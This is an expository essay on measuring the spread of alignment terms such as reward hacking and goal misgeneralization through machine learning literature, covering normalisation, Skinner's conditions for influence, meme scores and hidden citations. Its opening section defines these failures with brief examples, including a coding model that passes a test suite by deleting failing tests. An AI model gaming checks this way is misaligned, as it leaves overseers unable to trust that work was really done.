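# Tracing the adoption of technical terms in machine learning literature as evidence of influence

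## What tracing a technical term is meant to show

Term tracing is a way of studying how ideas spread through a body of writing. A researcher searches a corpus for a technical word or phrase and notes who used it and when. A corpus is a dated collection of texts, such as the abstracts on arXiv, where machine learning researchers post their papers. Historians of ideas have long done something like this by hand, with books and pamphlets. Scientometrics, the quantitative study of scholarly activity, does it with databases of papers and reference lists. The method is convenient for machine learning because the field's literature is mostly online and easy to date.

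People tend to trace a term to credit a research group with influencing the field, on the grounds that the group coined the term and other authors adopted it. A search can more or less settle who used the term first and how far it spread. Influence has to be inferred from those facts, and growing use of the term supports that inference only if other explanations for the growth are less likely.

The claim can be applied to three terms from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. All three describe ways in which training goes wrong. In much AI training, a program gives the system's behaviour a score, called a reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Reward hacking is getting a high score through behaviour the designers did not want, as when a coding model passes a test suite by deleting the tests that fail. Specification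 gaming is satisfying the literal statement of an objective without achieving what its author intended. For example, a scheduling program told to leave no delivery marked late might cancel every delivery that is running behind. Authors often use the two terms as synonyms.

Goal misgeneralization is a different failure because the reward was correct. In a new situation, the system keeps its abilities but pursues an unintended goal. Suppose engineers reward a robot for reaching its charger, and the charger is under a window in every training room. In a new room with the charger on the opposite wall, the robot steers around the furniture to the window and stops.

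### Influence and adoption

Adoption is the use of a term by authors who did not coin it, whatever their reasons. Earlier work influences later work if, without the earlier work, the later researchers would have done theirs differently, or later, or not at all.

Social science has similar definitions. Carvalho (2023), in *Sur l'influence en histoire des idées*, a methodological essay on what historians mean by "influence", cites a 1955 article by James March for the idea that influence is the difference between what one could have predicted a person would do and what the person then did. Some sociologists add that the influencer must have intended the effect. Carvalho drops that requirement for the history of ideas, arguing that every thinker hopes to be influential and that historians need to establish what acted on the later author. Likewise, whether a research group coined a term in the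 hope of shaping the field has no bearing on whether it did.

An earlier paper's influence is the difference between the literature that exists and the literature that would have existed without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so people readily use the adoption of the paper's terms, which they can observe, as a substitute.

A paper that coins a term usually contains other things too, such as an experiment, an argument or a list of examples. The term and the rest of the paper can influence later work independently. One team might describe a failure nobody had noticed and change what other laboratories test for, even though its name for the failure is soon forgotten. Another might report nothing new but coin the word that the whole field ends up using. Counting uses of the two terms would give the second team all the credit.

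### Five explanations of the same curve

Suppose that the number of papers containing "reward hacking" climbs year after year. At least five things could produce the climb.

1. Influence on the work itself. A laboratory reads a paper on reward hacking, adds a check to its training runs that it would not otherwise have added, and uses the paper's term when it reports the results.
2. Relabeling, which is applying a new term to work that existed already, or that its authors would have done anyway, without changing the work. A group that has spent years repairing badly chosen reward functions puts "reward hacking" in the title of its next paper and runs the experiments it had already planned.
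3. A common cause, meaning an outside event that leads several groups to the same subject and vocabulary independently. A new kind of model starts cheating on its tests in plain view, and ten laboratories write about it within a few months in much the same words.
4. Growth of the whole literature. With invented numbers, a phrase that occurs in 20 of 10,000 papers in one year and in 60 of 30,000 papers some years later has tripled its count while its share has stayed at 0.2 percent.
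5. Semantic drift, a change in what a term refers to while its spelling stays the same. "Reward hacking" comes to cover any irritating habit of a chatbot, and papers on subjects its coiners never touched begin to swell the count.

All of these can affect the same curve, and in a popular field they probably do, but some are harder to deal with than others.

Growth in the literature is the easiest to correct for, since a researcher can divide by the size of the corpus, but people do forget to. Scharnhorst and Garfield (2010), in *Tracing scientific influence*, met this problem when they followed the citations of a 1968 paper by the sociologist Robert K. Merton on the "Matthew effect", the tendency of famous scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for the same contribution. They found 741 citations up to June 2009. The annual number stayed between about 5 and 20 for more than thirty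 years, then rose sharply from 2002. Scharnhorst and Garfield knew that their database had been growing too, and concluded only that the reception of Merton's work was continuing. The number of journals with a citing paper also went up, but a growing database adds journals as well as papers.

Relabeling is harder to detect, because a relabeled paper and an influenced paper both contain the term and may both cite its source. They differ in what the authors would have done if they had not encountered the term, and authors seldom write that down.

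Relabeling may also change the research that follows it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that where the field's boundary is drawn affects what researchers have to read, who collaborates with whom, which trends are taken seriously and whom the public treats as an expert. If they are right, a group that only renames its work this year may gain different readers and collaborators, and be doing different work three years from now. They draw on the sociology of academic disciplines and do not measure what any particular label did, so whether a label had such effects has to be checked case by case. A verdict of "only relabeling" therefore applies to the papers examined and may not hold for later ones.

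### Skinner's conditions

Historians of political thought argued decades ago about when similarities between books show influence. In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), Quentin Skinner complained that a historian reads an argument in a later work, remembers a similar one in an earlier work, and comes to suppose that the later writer meant to refer to the earlier. The historian then says the first book "influenced" the second, when the only link between them may be one the historian has made.

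Skinner did not want to abolish the concept. As Carvalho reports, he thought most explanations by influence purely mythological and yet held that the concept was far from empty. He therefore set conditions. In Carvalho's summary, a historian may say that an earlier author A influenced a later author B only if:

- the historian knows that B studied A's works, and there is a genuine similarity between their doctrines;
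- B could not have found the relevant doctrine in any author other than A;
- the probability that the similarity is accidental is very low, which is to say that B could not have arrived at the doctrine independently.

The claim that Thomas Hobbes influenced John Locke, common in histories of political thought, fails this test. Skinner points out that Locke never explicitly discusses Hobbes.

A shared term alone meets none of the conditions for influence. If two papers use "reward hacking" and one is by the people who coined it, the other team may still not have studied that paper, since people also pick up words from talks, colleagues and social media. The two teams may also mean different behaviours by the phrase, so their ideas may not be similar.

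The more successful a term is, the harder it is to show that a later author had no other source for it. An author has few possible sources when three papers contain a phrase, but many when a thousand do, and earlier writers may have described the same behaviour under another name. So the steep curve that people offer as proof of influence also shows that later authors had plenty of other places to find the idea. Coincidence is also possible when a behaviour appears in systems that many laboratories train, because several teams can notice it independently and choose the same obvious word.

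The word has some value as evidence. Two teams are unlikely to invent a compound as odd as "goal misgeneralization" separately, so a later use of it probably derives from the first, directly or indirectly. Separate invention is easier to believe for "reward hacking", which combines two ordinary words. But this is evidence of where the word came from, whereas Skinner's conditions concern the doctrine, which may have a different origin from its name.

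Resemblance between texts has misled scholars even when they compared whole passages. Carvalho describes a dispute over the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen of 1789. In 1895 the German jurist Georg Jellinek argued that it derived essentially from the bills of rights of the American states, and he set passages side by side in tables to prove it. The French political scientist Émile Boutmy, also comparing texts, replied in 1902 that the French Enlightenment, beginning with Rousseau's *Social Contract*, was just as important a source. Each man found the likeness he was looking for, partly, Carvalho suggests, out of national feeling. Later research treats the Declaration as the product of many compromises, with no single source. Jellinek's method could not have revealed his mistake, because a matching passage in Virginia's declaration of 1776 does not rule out a match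 in another text.

One fair objection to Skinner's conditions is that they are too strict to be useful. The historian Francis Oakley found them paralysing. Skinner gave no example of a case that passes, and Carvalho notes that Skinner was unsure whether anyone could satisfy the condition about independent discovery. That condition is also stricter than the definition of influence as a difference made to later work. A paper that leads a laboratory to a problem two years before the laboratory would have found it unaided has still made a difference. This matters in machine learning, where several groups often close in on the same result at once, so much of the influence may consist of helping people reach results sooner. The conditions are more useful as a checklist that allows partial credit than as a test that a case must pass in full.

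Carvalho's own favourable example shows what strong evidence can look like. In 1767 Catherine II of Russia issued the *Nakaz*, an instruction to the commission that was to draft a new code of laws. At least 245 of its 526 articles come from Montesquieu. Records show that she had his *Spirit of the Laws* in 1754 and again in 1765, while she was preparing the text, and in 1765 she wrote to the philosopher d'Alembert that she had pillaged Montesquieu without naming him. Together, the extent of the copying, the dated records of her reading and her confession make it very hard to believe that the *Nakaz* would have read the same without him. They are weaker evidence that he influenced what she did as a ruler. Carvalho remarks that she read Montesquieu in order to reform Russia, which had nothing to do with Montesquieu's purpose in writing, and she might have pursued the same reforms using another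 author's sentences.

### Where the word and the idea come apart

All of this assumes that a search for the term finds the papers that contain the idea. Such a search often misses papers that contain it, and it also returns papers that don't.

An idea can be present where the term is missing, most plainly in work that predates the term or comes from a neighbouring field with its own vocabulary. Success can also hide an idea's origin, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) describes this as a contribution becoming such common knowledge that people no longer cite it explicitly. Scharnhorst and Garfield note that after a peak in recognition an idea may pass into textbooks, or live on under the name of an effect without a reference. Naming an idea without citing the paper that introduced it is a hidden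 citation, which a word search can still find. Once authors stop using the name too, the search finds nothing, even if the idea shapes their work.

People can disagree about whether an idea is present in a paper. Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On that view, research on algorithmic bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy is AI safety research, although people in the field often treat it as marginal or as something else. Someone who reserves the phrase for catastrophic risks would not count its absence from those papers as an omission. Anyone counting the cases that a term misses has to define the idea first, and the count will depend on that definition.

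A term can also be present where the idea is missing. Skinner's example is Marsilius of Padua, who wrote about the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of a sovereign people. Modern scholars, recognising the vocabulary, debated whether he should be credited with founding the doctrine of the separation of powers. But Marsilius took his remarks from Aristotle's *Politics*, and they did not concern political freedom. The doctrine grew from a historical argument about how Rome's republic became an empire, and that argument first appeared some two centuries after his death. Skinner advised studying "not the meanings of the words, but their use", and even claimed that an idea has no history of its own, only various people who used the words for various purposes.

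A term tracer need not accept a position that strong, but simpler forms of the problem are common. A term can appear in a paper that disagrees with it, or in a list of things the paper will not study. "Goal misgeneralization" occurs once in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own paper, undefined and in passing, in a sentence about why some researchers expect advanced AI systems to have goals at odds with human flourishing. The paper is about how to define a field and contains no experiment on what any system learned, but a search for the phrase would still count it.

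## Counting how often a term appears

The simplest way to trace a term is to count it. A researcher chooses a corpus, lists the phrases to search for, decides which part of each paper to search, counts the papers that match, divides by the total number of papers and plots the result by year. The choice made at each step can change the shape of the curve, sometimes by a lot.

### From a corpus to a curve

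The first step is choosing a corpus, because a count covers only the texts in it. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The collection excludes workshop papers, journals, preprints and industry reports. This makes sense for studying what passes peer review, but the corpus would be a poor one for finding the first use of an alignment term, since alignment researchers often try out a phrase in a preprint or blog post before it appears at a conference.

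A researcher can search for a term in abstracts or in full text. Authors who put a term in the title or abstract are usually presenting their work under that name. The full text also contains passing mentions and the titles in the bibliography, so searching it finds more papers, but each match is weaker evidence of the paper's purpose. The searched text has to be available for every year on the plot. In the Web of Science, a large database of journal articles, 99 percent of the papers with abstracts date from after 1985. In a search of abstracts, a phrase that historians had used for decades can appear new in the year their journals started printing abstracts.

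Counting papers is also better than counting occurrences, because otherwise one survey that uses "reward hacking" eighty times weighs as much as eighty papers that each use it once.

The last step before plotting is to divide the count by a total, and the choice of total matters more than it seems to. In the following example, the numbers are invented, and every paper that uses the phrase is about reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards.

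| | Earlier year | Later year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that use the phrase | 10 | 60 | 6 times |
| All papers in the corpus | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 times |
| Share of all papers | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 times |
| Reinforcement learning papers | 500 | 3,000 | 6 times |
| Share of reinforcement learning papers | 2% | 2% | none |

Six times as many papers use the phrase, but its share of the corpus has only doubled, and its share of reinforcement learning papers has not grown. The share of all papers is a fair measure of the phrase's prominence, but the share within the subfield is usually better evidence of influence because it removes growth that the phrase's coiners did not cause. If their paper drew people into reinforcement learning, though, dividing by the subfield also removes some of their influence. The first-year count is also so small that three papers more or fewer would put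 the growth in overall share anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.9 times.

Silva counted 34 AI safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a 38-fold increase. The ten conferences were accepting nearly three times as many papers by then, so the share of safety papers rose 13-fold, from 0.5 to 6.4 percent. That is still very fast growth, but it's about a third of the increase in the raw count. Within safety research, the share of papers on agent foundations, its most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent. Those shares work out to 6 papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025, so the share fell because the rest of safety research grew.

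### Choosing the search terms

Authors write the same term in several ways, so a search for only one form can undercount it. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published the keyword list they used to locate safety research in a map of the scientific literature. They searched separately for "failsafe", "fail-safe" and "fail safe", and for any word beginning "interpretab", which catches both "interpretable" and "interpretability". A search for "reward hacking" would similarly need to include "reward-hacking", "reward hacks" and perhaps "hacks its reward".

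Toner and Acharya also left out "distributional shift", which means that a system meets conditions unlike those in its training data, because researchers use the term across many areas of machine learning. It plainly belonged to their subject. They had taken a description of robustness research from the AI company DeepMind that listed it as one of three safety problems, along with adversarial inputs (inputs that someone designs to make a system fail) and unsafe exploration, and they kept keywords for the other two. Including "distributional shift" would have brought in many papers with no connection to safety, but omitting it excluded any paper on the safety side of distributional shift that used none of their other keywords.

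Their list also omits "reward hacking", although it includes its common synonym, "specification gaming". Toner and Acharya could tolerate this because they used the keywords only to find clusters of papers to examine. The map groups papers into clusters by their citations, and any cluster made up mostly of AI papers qualified if at least 5 percent of its papers matched a keyword. A paper that matched no keyword could therefore still be included as part of a qualifying cluster. Forty-two clusters qualified. Toner and Acharya then read titles and abstracts and kept eight, discarding clusters on topics such as spelling correction, which had presumably qualified because "error correction" was on the keyword list. Someone who only counts matches has no later stage that can make up for flaws in the list.

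Anyone can check a word count by reading a random sample of the matches. Toner and Acharya did this for clusters of papers and estimated that 62 to 96 percent of each cluster they kept was relevant. If 30 of 100 sampled matches use the phrase for something else, the word count should come down by about 30 percent. Early and late years need separate samples, because the proportion of stray matches may have changed, which would itself produce a trend.

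### The several senses of "alignment"

Dropping a broad term doesn't help someone who is studying that term. "Alignment" is hard to count because it has other meanings outside AI safety. In machine translation, word alignment means matching the words of a sentence to the words of its translation, and in biology, sequence alignment means lining up strands of DNA or proteins to compare them. Silva gives image registration, the fitting of one picture over another, as a further sense. Someone who counted "alignment" in machine learning abstracts would add all of these together, so an increase in protein modelling papers would look like growth in AI safety research.

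Searching for a longer phrase such as "AI alignment", which is on the CSET list, excludes most unrelated uses of "alignment". It also misses papers that use "alignment" alone because readers are expected to know which sense is meant, and this shortening probably becomes more common as a term catches on. A count of the longer phrase may therefore level off while the idea is still spreading.

Silva had a language model read each abstract instead of matching keywords. The model first sorted the papers into four classes (ethics, safety, reliability and general machine learning) using written definitions, and kept doubtful cases. A second pass with a longer prompt checked whether safety was at least a co-equal goal of each paper, which cut 3,172 candidates to 2,182. Silva reran samples with a model from a different company. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98 percent of first-pass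 cases. They agreed less well on the second pass, where Cohen's kappa was 0.46 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

This solves the problem of a term having several senses, but it no longer counts vocabulary. The thirteenfold rise is an estimate of growth in the number of papers that fit a definition of safety, whatever words they use, and it depends heavily on that definition. Silva compared the labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified papers from overlapping conferences under a broader definition of safety. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, only 27 percent were in Silva's safety class. Most of the others were classed as reliability or general machine learning.

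Silva argues that AI safety neglects harm to Black people, and tested whether abstracts about racial harm describe it in the language of safety or of ethics. Of 254 such papers, 3 used safety language. The 254 include research on safety's own techniques, such as filters for toxic text that treat speakers of African American English worse, which the researchers presented as ethics. The classification prompt assigned most work on social bias to the ethics class by design, but the model recorded the wording independently of the class. A vocabulary can therefore grow very quickly in one field and barely enter the literature of a neighboring one, even where both study the same systems.

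### What predicts that a new phrase will spread

People who trace a term usually pick one that succeeded, which makes it hard to say what success depends on. Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*, avoided this problem by collecting new phrases whether or not they caught on. They searched the titles and abstracts of 38.6 million Web of Science articles from 1900 to 2016. A program extracted sequences of words that occur together as units, and 624,934 candidate phrases remained after cleaning.

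At the start of any corpus, every phrase is appearing for the first time, so Cheng and colleagues needed a way to identify the phrases that were actually new. The usual solution is a burn-in period, a stretch of early years used only to build a list of existing phrases. The number of first appearances starts high, falls as the list fills up, and eventually settles into steady growth. Cheng and colleagues judged that steady growth began around 1992, and they counted the 56,540 phrases that first appeared from 1993 onward as new. Moving the start year between 1992 and 1996 hardly changed their results.

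The number itself is less reliable. In *Will This Idea Spread Beyond Academia?* (2020), Cao, Cheng and colleagues, an overlapping team, had run the same phrase-finding program on the same 38,578,016 papers with a burn-in to 1995, and reported about 450,000 new concepts, roughly eight times as many. Differences in cleaning probably explain most of the gap, and neither figure is a count of the ideas science produced.

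The list also includes terms for things that no paper introduced. Alongside "dark energy" and "smartphone", it has "Hurricane Katrina", "Harry Potter" and the Fukushima nuclear accident, which entered the literature because of events outside it. Another entry, dated 1992, is "prostate cancer PCa". Doctors had long known about prostate cancer, and only the abbreviation was new. These two cases match two of the rival explanations for a rising curve, a common cause and relabeling respectively, and the counting procedure treats both the same way as a discovery.

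Cheng and colleagues measured diffusion as the number of articles that used a phrase in the following year, counting each article once. They did not divide by the size of the corpus. Instead they put the phrase's age and its year of first appearance into a statistical model, along with its field, the standing of the journals and other controls, and asked what else predicted wide use. They report each effect for a rise of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the phrases typically differ:

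- when authors kept using a phrase alongside the same established phrases from one year to the next, the expected number of articles was 53 percent higher;
- when those neighbouring phrases were closely related to one another, as they are inside an established research topic, it was 25 percent higher;
- when the neighbours were prominent phrases, it was 15 percent higher;
- when the authors using the phrase had often written papers with one another, it was 15 percent lower.

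Well-connected authors increased a phrase's spread by only about 5 percent. So phrases spread most when they had a settled use in existing research and when people who did not work together adopted them. Most of these effects were larger for older phrases.

Some of this may be circular, because both measures depend on how widely a phrase is used. The terms that appear alongside a phrase will nearly always change from one year to the next if it is in two papers a year, but can hardly change if it is in nine hundred. Collaboration is measured as the fraction of all possible pairs of authors who have worked together, which tends to shrink as the number of authors grows. The study's showcase example is "gene ontology", a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do. In 1999 the phrase had 11 authors on one article and a collaboration score of 1.0. By 2016 it had 6,154 authors and a score of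 0.0009, while its consistency score had risen from 0.51 to 0.98. The main models do not control for how many articles were already using a phrase, so part of what they detect may be that popular phrases stay popular.

"Gene ontology" is also a term whose adoption came with a change in the work. Biologists had been describing the genes of each species in separate vocabularies, which made the genes hard to compare, and the new scheme let them search for genes with similar functions across species. But Cheng and colleagues know this from the history of the project rather than from the curve, which relabeling alone could have produced.

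### Reach as well as number

Two phrases can appear in the same number of papers even if one stays within a single specialty and the other spreads across many. Berkes and Gaetani (2026), in *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, a conference paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), measured how widely new concepts spread in biomedicine. They used abstracts from PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, with 1970 to 1979 as the burn-in period. They counted a sequence of adjacent words as a new concept if no earlier abstract had contained it and it appeared in a standard thesaurus of medical terms. The thesaurus, which has no equivalent in alignment research, also solves the synonym problem by mapping "HIV" and "human immunodeficiency virus" to the same entry.

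For each concept, they took the papers that used it within a year of its first appearance and those that used it within ten years. They used a language model to convert every abstract into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The reach of a concept is the median distance between the abstracts that introduced it and those that adopted it. For scale, a well-known paper on immunity in fruit flies is 0.33 away from another paper on the same narrow subject, 0.58 from one on immunity in mammals, and 0.74 from one in a largely unrelated area of biomedicine.

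Reach fell steadily. Concepts from 2009 had a median distance about 0.06 lower than concepts from 1980, roughly half a standard deviation. Berkes and Gaetani compared concepts with similar numbers of introducing and adopting papers, so a 2009 concept typically spread less far than a 1980 concept with the same count.

Embeddings reflect style as well as subject, so the distances call for some caution. When a language model rewrote the fruit fly abstract in plainer words, the result was 0.20 away from the original, more than three times the total fall in reach. Random differences in style should not add up to a trend over thirty years, but a general drift in how biologists write could. To test this, Berkes and Gaetani replaced the real adopters of each concept with random papers from the same year and subject area. The distances for these substitutes rose slightly over the period, so biomedical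 abstracts had not generally grown more alike, and the narrowing seems to be real.

Their explanation is that scientists introduce new concepts in increasingly technical language. The share of common words in the abstracts that introduced concepts fell by about 4 percentage points, and concepts spread further when that share was higher. The same concept also did better in fields that already knew the vocabulary of its first papers. A typical difference in familiarity was associated with an increase of more than 5 percentage points in the chance that a field would adopt the concept at all. The study is observational, and the fields that knew the vocabulary may also have had the most use for the concept, but comparing fields within each concept and subject area considerably reduces that concern. If the finding holds, an idea can spread further than an equally useful one because its authors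 wrote more plainly.

### Excess over an expected frequency

For some words, we can also estimate how often they would have appeared without a particular influence. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues devised a way to do this in 2024 to find out how many biomedical abstracts had been written with help from language models, which use certain words, such as "delves", unusually often. They projected each word's earlier trend to 2024 and treated any use above that projection as a trace of language models.

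One study projected expected word frequencies for 2024 from 2021 and 2022, because ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and abstracts from 2023 might already show its effects. As an invented example, suppose a word appeared in 1.0 percent of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1 percent in 2022. If it kept gaining 0.1 points a year, it would appear in 1.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.3 percent in 2024. If the real figure for 2024 is 2.6 percent, the word appears twice as often as expected, and the excess is 1.3 points. Provided nothing else was pushing the word up, at least 1.3 percent of abstracts contain it because of language models. The true share of affected abstracts is probably higher, since many will not include that word.

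This baseline is credible when the word was in steady use for years beforehand, when enough papers contain it that chance has little effect on the figure, and when the supposed cause has a clear date with no similar event near it. Researchers can check the first two conditions by making the same projection from an earlier year and comparing it with the actual figure. The third requires knowledge of the field. In 2020, the pandemic made many ordinary words much more common in biomedical abstracts, and a researcher projecting from 2018 and 2019 would have attributed the excess to whatever they were studying.

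The method does not work for a newly coined term because the term has no earlier trend. Its expected frequency is zero, so every use counts as excess, and the ratio of observed to expected frequency is undefined. The counts can show that the coiners influenced wording, but not whether they opened up a new subject or relabeled an old one.

The subject may have a usable baseline if people were already writing about it under other names. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the older names together appear in 0.30 percent of papers, a share that has been growing by 0.05 points a year, and then a new name becomes popular. If the combined share of old and new names stays on the earlier trend, authors have most likely been relabeling, though they may also have changed how they do the work without writing more papers about it. If the combined share rises well above the trend, something has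 brought extra work to the subject, but the count cannot show whether that was the paper that coined the name or something that led to both the paper and the extra work.

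## Following a phrase along citation links

A yearly count shows how many papers use a phrase but not where their authors picked it up. Reference lists hold some of that information. If a paper uses "reward hacking" and cites an earlier paper that uses it, its authors have had some contact with a possible source. If none of the papers it cites use the phrase, its authors either learned it some other way or left out the reference.

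Kuhn, Perc and Helbing (2014) turned this into a formula in *Inheritance patterns in citation networks reveal scientific memes*. They took the word "meme" from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who coined it, by analogy with genes, for pieces of culture that people copy from one another. They define a scientific meme as a word or phrase that tends to reappear in the papers that cite a paper containing it.

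### Sticking and sparking

Call any paper that contains the phrase a carrier. Some papers in the corpus cite at least one carrier and the rest cite none. The sticking factor is the share of papers that use the phrase among those that cite a carrier. The sparking factor is the share that use it among those that cite no carrier. Dividing one by the other gives the propagation score:

P = sticking factor ÷ sparking factor

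If P is 60, a paper that cites a carrier is 60 times as likely to use the phrase as a paper that cites none. If P is 1, citing a carrier makes no difference, which is roughly what Kuhn and colleagues found for words like "of" and "the".

They then multiplied P by f, the share of all papers in the corpus that carry the phrase, to get the meme score, M = f × P. They used both factors because neither ranks phrases well alone. "Method" is very frequent, but its use hardly depends on what a paper cites, while a phrase can have a very high P and appear in only a handful of papers.

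Here are two invented cases, each in a corpus of 10,000 papers.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that cite a carrier | 400 | 400 |
| Those of them that use the phrase | 120 | 40 |
| Sticking factor | 30% | 10% |
| Papers that cite no carrier | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Those of them that use the phrase | 48 | 128 |
| Sparking factor | 0.5% | 1.33% |
| Propagation score P | 60 | 7.5 |
| Carriers in total | 168 | 168 |
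| Meme score M | 1.01 | 0.13 |

Both phrases have 168 carriers, so a frequency count would not distinguish them. In Case A, 71 percent of the carriers cite another carrier, compared with 24 percent in Case B. Case A looks like a phrase that people pick up from the papers they read. In Case B, most authors either met the phrase outside the papers they cite, such as in a talk or blog post, or arrived at it separately. A common cause would tend to produce something like Case B, because several groups would start writing about the same event before they had read one another's work.

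The plain formula misbehaves when the counts are small. Suppose that only two papers in the 10,000 contain some odd phrase, that the later one cites the earlier, and that no other paper cites either. The sticking factor is 1 out of 1, the sparking factor is 1 out of 9,999, and P comes to 9,999. The meme score is then 2.0, about twice that of Case A, on the strength of one citation. P is also undefined if no paper cites a carrier, because the sticking factor is then 0 divided by 0. Kuhn and colleagues fixed both problems by adding a small constant, δ. Write C for the number of papers that cite a carrier and c for those of them that use the phrase, and N and n for the same two counts among papers that cite no carrier. Then:

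P = [c ÷ (C + δ)] ÷ [(n + δ) ÷ (N + δ)]

This is equivalent to adding δ imaginary papers that contain every phrase and cite nothing, and another δ that contain no phrases and cite everything. With δ = 3, the value they used, the odd phrase's meme score falls from 2.0 to 0.13. Case A changes little, with its P falling from 60 to 56 and its meme score from 1.01 to 0.94.

Short phrases can also get a high score by "free-riding" on longer ones. "Littlest" is rare in physics outside "the littlest Higgs model", so it gets nearly the same P as the whole name. Kuhn and colleagues therefore left a paper out of c if the short phrase appears only inside the same longer phrase, both in that paper and in all the carriers it cites. Scores for "hacking" and "reward hacking" would need the same correction. The correction is imperfect, since "black" still came 29th in their ranking of physics phrases, where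 "black hole" came 8th.

### What the tests measured

Kuhn and colleagues computed the scores on 47.1 million publication records. Over 46 million came from the Web of Science, and the rest from an open-access biomedical collection and the journals of the American Physical Society. They ran most of their tests on the physics papers, nearly half a million dating from 1893 to 2009, and searched only titles and abstracts.

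They gave two doctoral students with physics degrees the 150 phrases with the highest meme scores, mixed with two random samples of 150 phrases that occurred in at least 100 papers. One sample was drawn with equal chances and the other in proportion to frequency. The students judged separately whether each phrase was an important physics concept that could head an entry in an encyclopedia of physics. Both said yes to 81 percent of the high scorers, compared with 25 percent of the equal-chance sample and 19 percent of the frequency-weighted sample. The program, which used only the text and the citations and no dictionary or grammar, ranked "loop quantum cosmology", "unparticle" and "sonoluminescence" highest.

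They also compared the ranking with 5,178 physics terms taken from Wikipedia. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the meme score got between 0.41 and 0.45 for every δ from 2 to 10. Several simpler rankings, including raw frequency and the largest change in frequency over time, stayed below 0.22. So a steep rise in a phrase's frequency is a rather poor guide even to whether the phrase names a concept.

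Kuhn and colleagues also shuffled the papers' texts within the fixed citation network, so that each abstract was paired with another paper's references. No text moved more than 1,000 places in order of publication, which roughly preserved the timing of each phrase. In the real network, about 1.4 million phrases had a meme score above zero, meaning that at least one paper containing the phrase cited another paper containing it. In the shuffled network, only 89,356 scored above zero, and the region of the plot where the top phrases had been was empty. They concluded that the shape of the network and the timing of papers can't explain the scores by themselves.

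These are good results for Kuhn and colleagues' purpose, which was to pick out the phrases that matter to a field. But none of the tests measured whether the carriers' work would have been different without the papers they cited. The shuffling test comes closest, but it doesn't rule out the most obvious alternative, that papers share phrases with the papers they cite because they are mostly on the same subject. Moving abstracts at random across all of physics separates each text from both its subject and the papers its authors learned from, and either separation would make the scores collapse.

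Case A shows how much this matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 560 of the 10,000 papers belong to one subfield, including all 400 that cite a carrier, and that 30 percent of the subfield's papers use the phrase regardless of what they cite. Then 120 of the 400 use it, as do 48 of the subfield's other 160 papers. If no paper outside the subfield uses it, the counts match those of Case A and P is 60. Within the subfield, however, P is 1, because papers that cite a carrier are no more likely to use the phrase than papers that don't.

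The remedy is to compute P inside the subfield, or to shuffle only among papers on the same subject. Fang and Evans (2025) met this problem in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, a study of how later papers use the work they cite. When they shuffled citations among papers matched only by year, they destroyed the clusters that fields form. In almost every shuffled link, the bibliography listing the cited paper contained none of that paper's own references and none of its other citers. They therefore swapped citations only between papers from the same year and either the same journal or the same research topic. Kuhn's score would be much more informative against a shuffle like theirs. Even a P of 1 within the subfield would not rule out influence, since a phrase that everyone in a small community hears at the same workshop will spread evenly through it, whoever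 cites whom.

### Relabelers who cite

A high P doesn't show whether papers were influenced or only relabeled, even with the subject held fixed. If a group runs the experiments it had already planned, but calls its subject "reward hacking" and cites the paper that coined the phrase, the formula counts its paper among the carriers that cite a carrier. That paper raises the sticking factor as much as one from a group that changed its plans. If 50 of the 120 papers in Case A were of this kind, P would still be 60.

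P also depends on citation habits. Suppose 20 of those relabelers drop the reference and cite no other carrier. They move to the other group, so the sticking factor becomes 100 out of 380, the sparking factor becomes 68 out of 9,620, and P drops from 60 to 37, though nobody's research has changed. An influenced team that forgot the reference would also lower P. The score gives some evidence of contact, which is where Skinner's conditions for influence begin, but people cite papers they have barely read.

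A single mention in an introduction is weak evidence of a courtesy citation, and so of relabeling, because papers often cite foundational work the same way. Fang and Evans studied where citations occur in about 3.2 million full texts. They called a citation foundational when the citing paper also cited more of the work that built on the cited paper than of the work the cited paper drew on. Papers cited this way were mentioned only 1.59 times on average in the text, and 45.7 percent of those mentions were in introductions.

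### Credit without a reference

Kuhn's formula counts a paper as a spark, a new origin of the phrase, if it uses the phrase but cites no other paper that does. But often the author took the phrase from a source so familiar that citing it seemed unnecessary. Merton called this obliteration by incorporation. While people still use the idea's name, it produces hidden citations, which are mentions of the idea without a citation to its source.

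Earlier studies of hidden citations had followed single phrases by hand. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, automated the search, mostly on 708,484 physics papers from arXiv. They worked out which phrases stand for which papers from the words scientists use when they cite.

1. They took the 9,999 most cited works in their data and collected the passages in which other papers cite them, keeping the three phrases just before each citation mark. This gave about 3.6 million pairs, each made up of a phrase and the work cited after it.
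2. A topic model, a statistical model that groups things that tend to occur together, sorted the pairs into 2,000 topics.
3. A phrase became a catchphrase of a topic if the model assigned at least 95 percent of its occurrences to that topic. A work became a founding paper of the topic if it made up at least 5 percent of the topic's pairs. Meng and colleagues set aside books and reviews, and kept the topics that had at least one catchphrase and one founding paper.
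4. They searched the full text of all the physics papers for the catchphrases. A paper that used a catchphrase and cited none of the topic's founding papers counted as a hidden citation.

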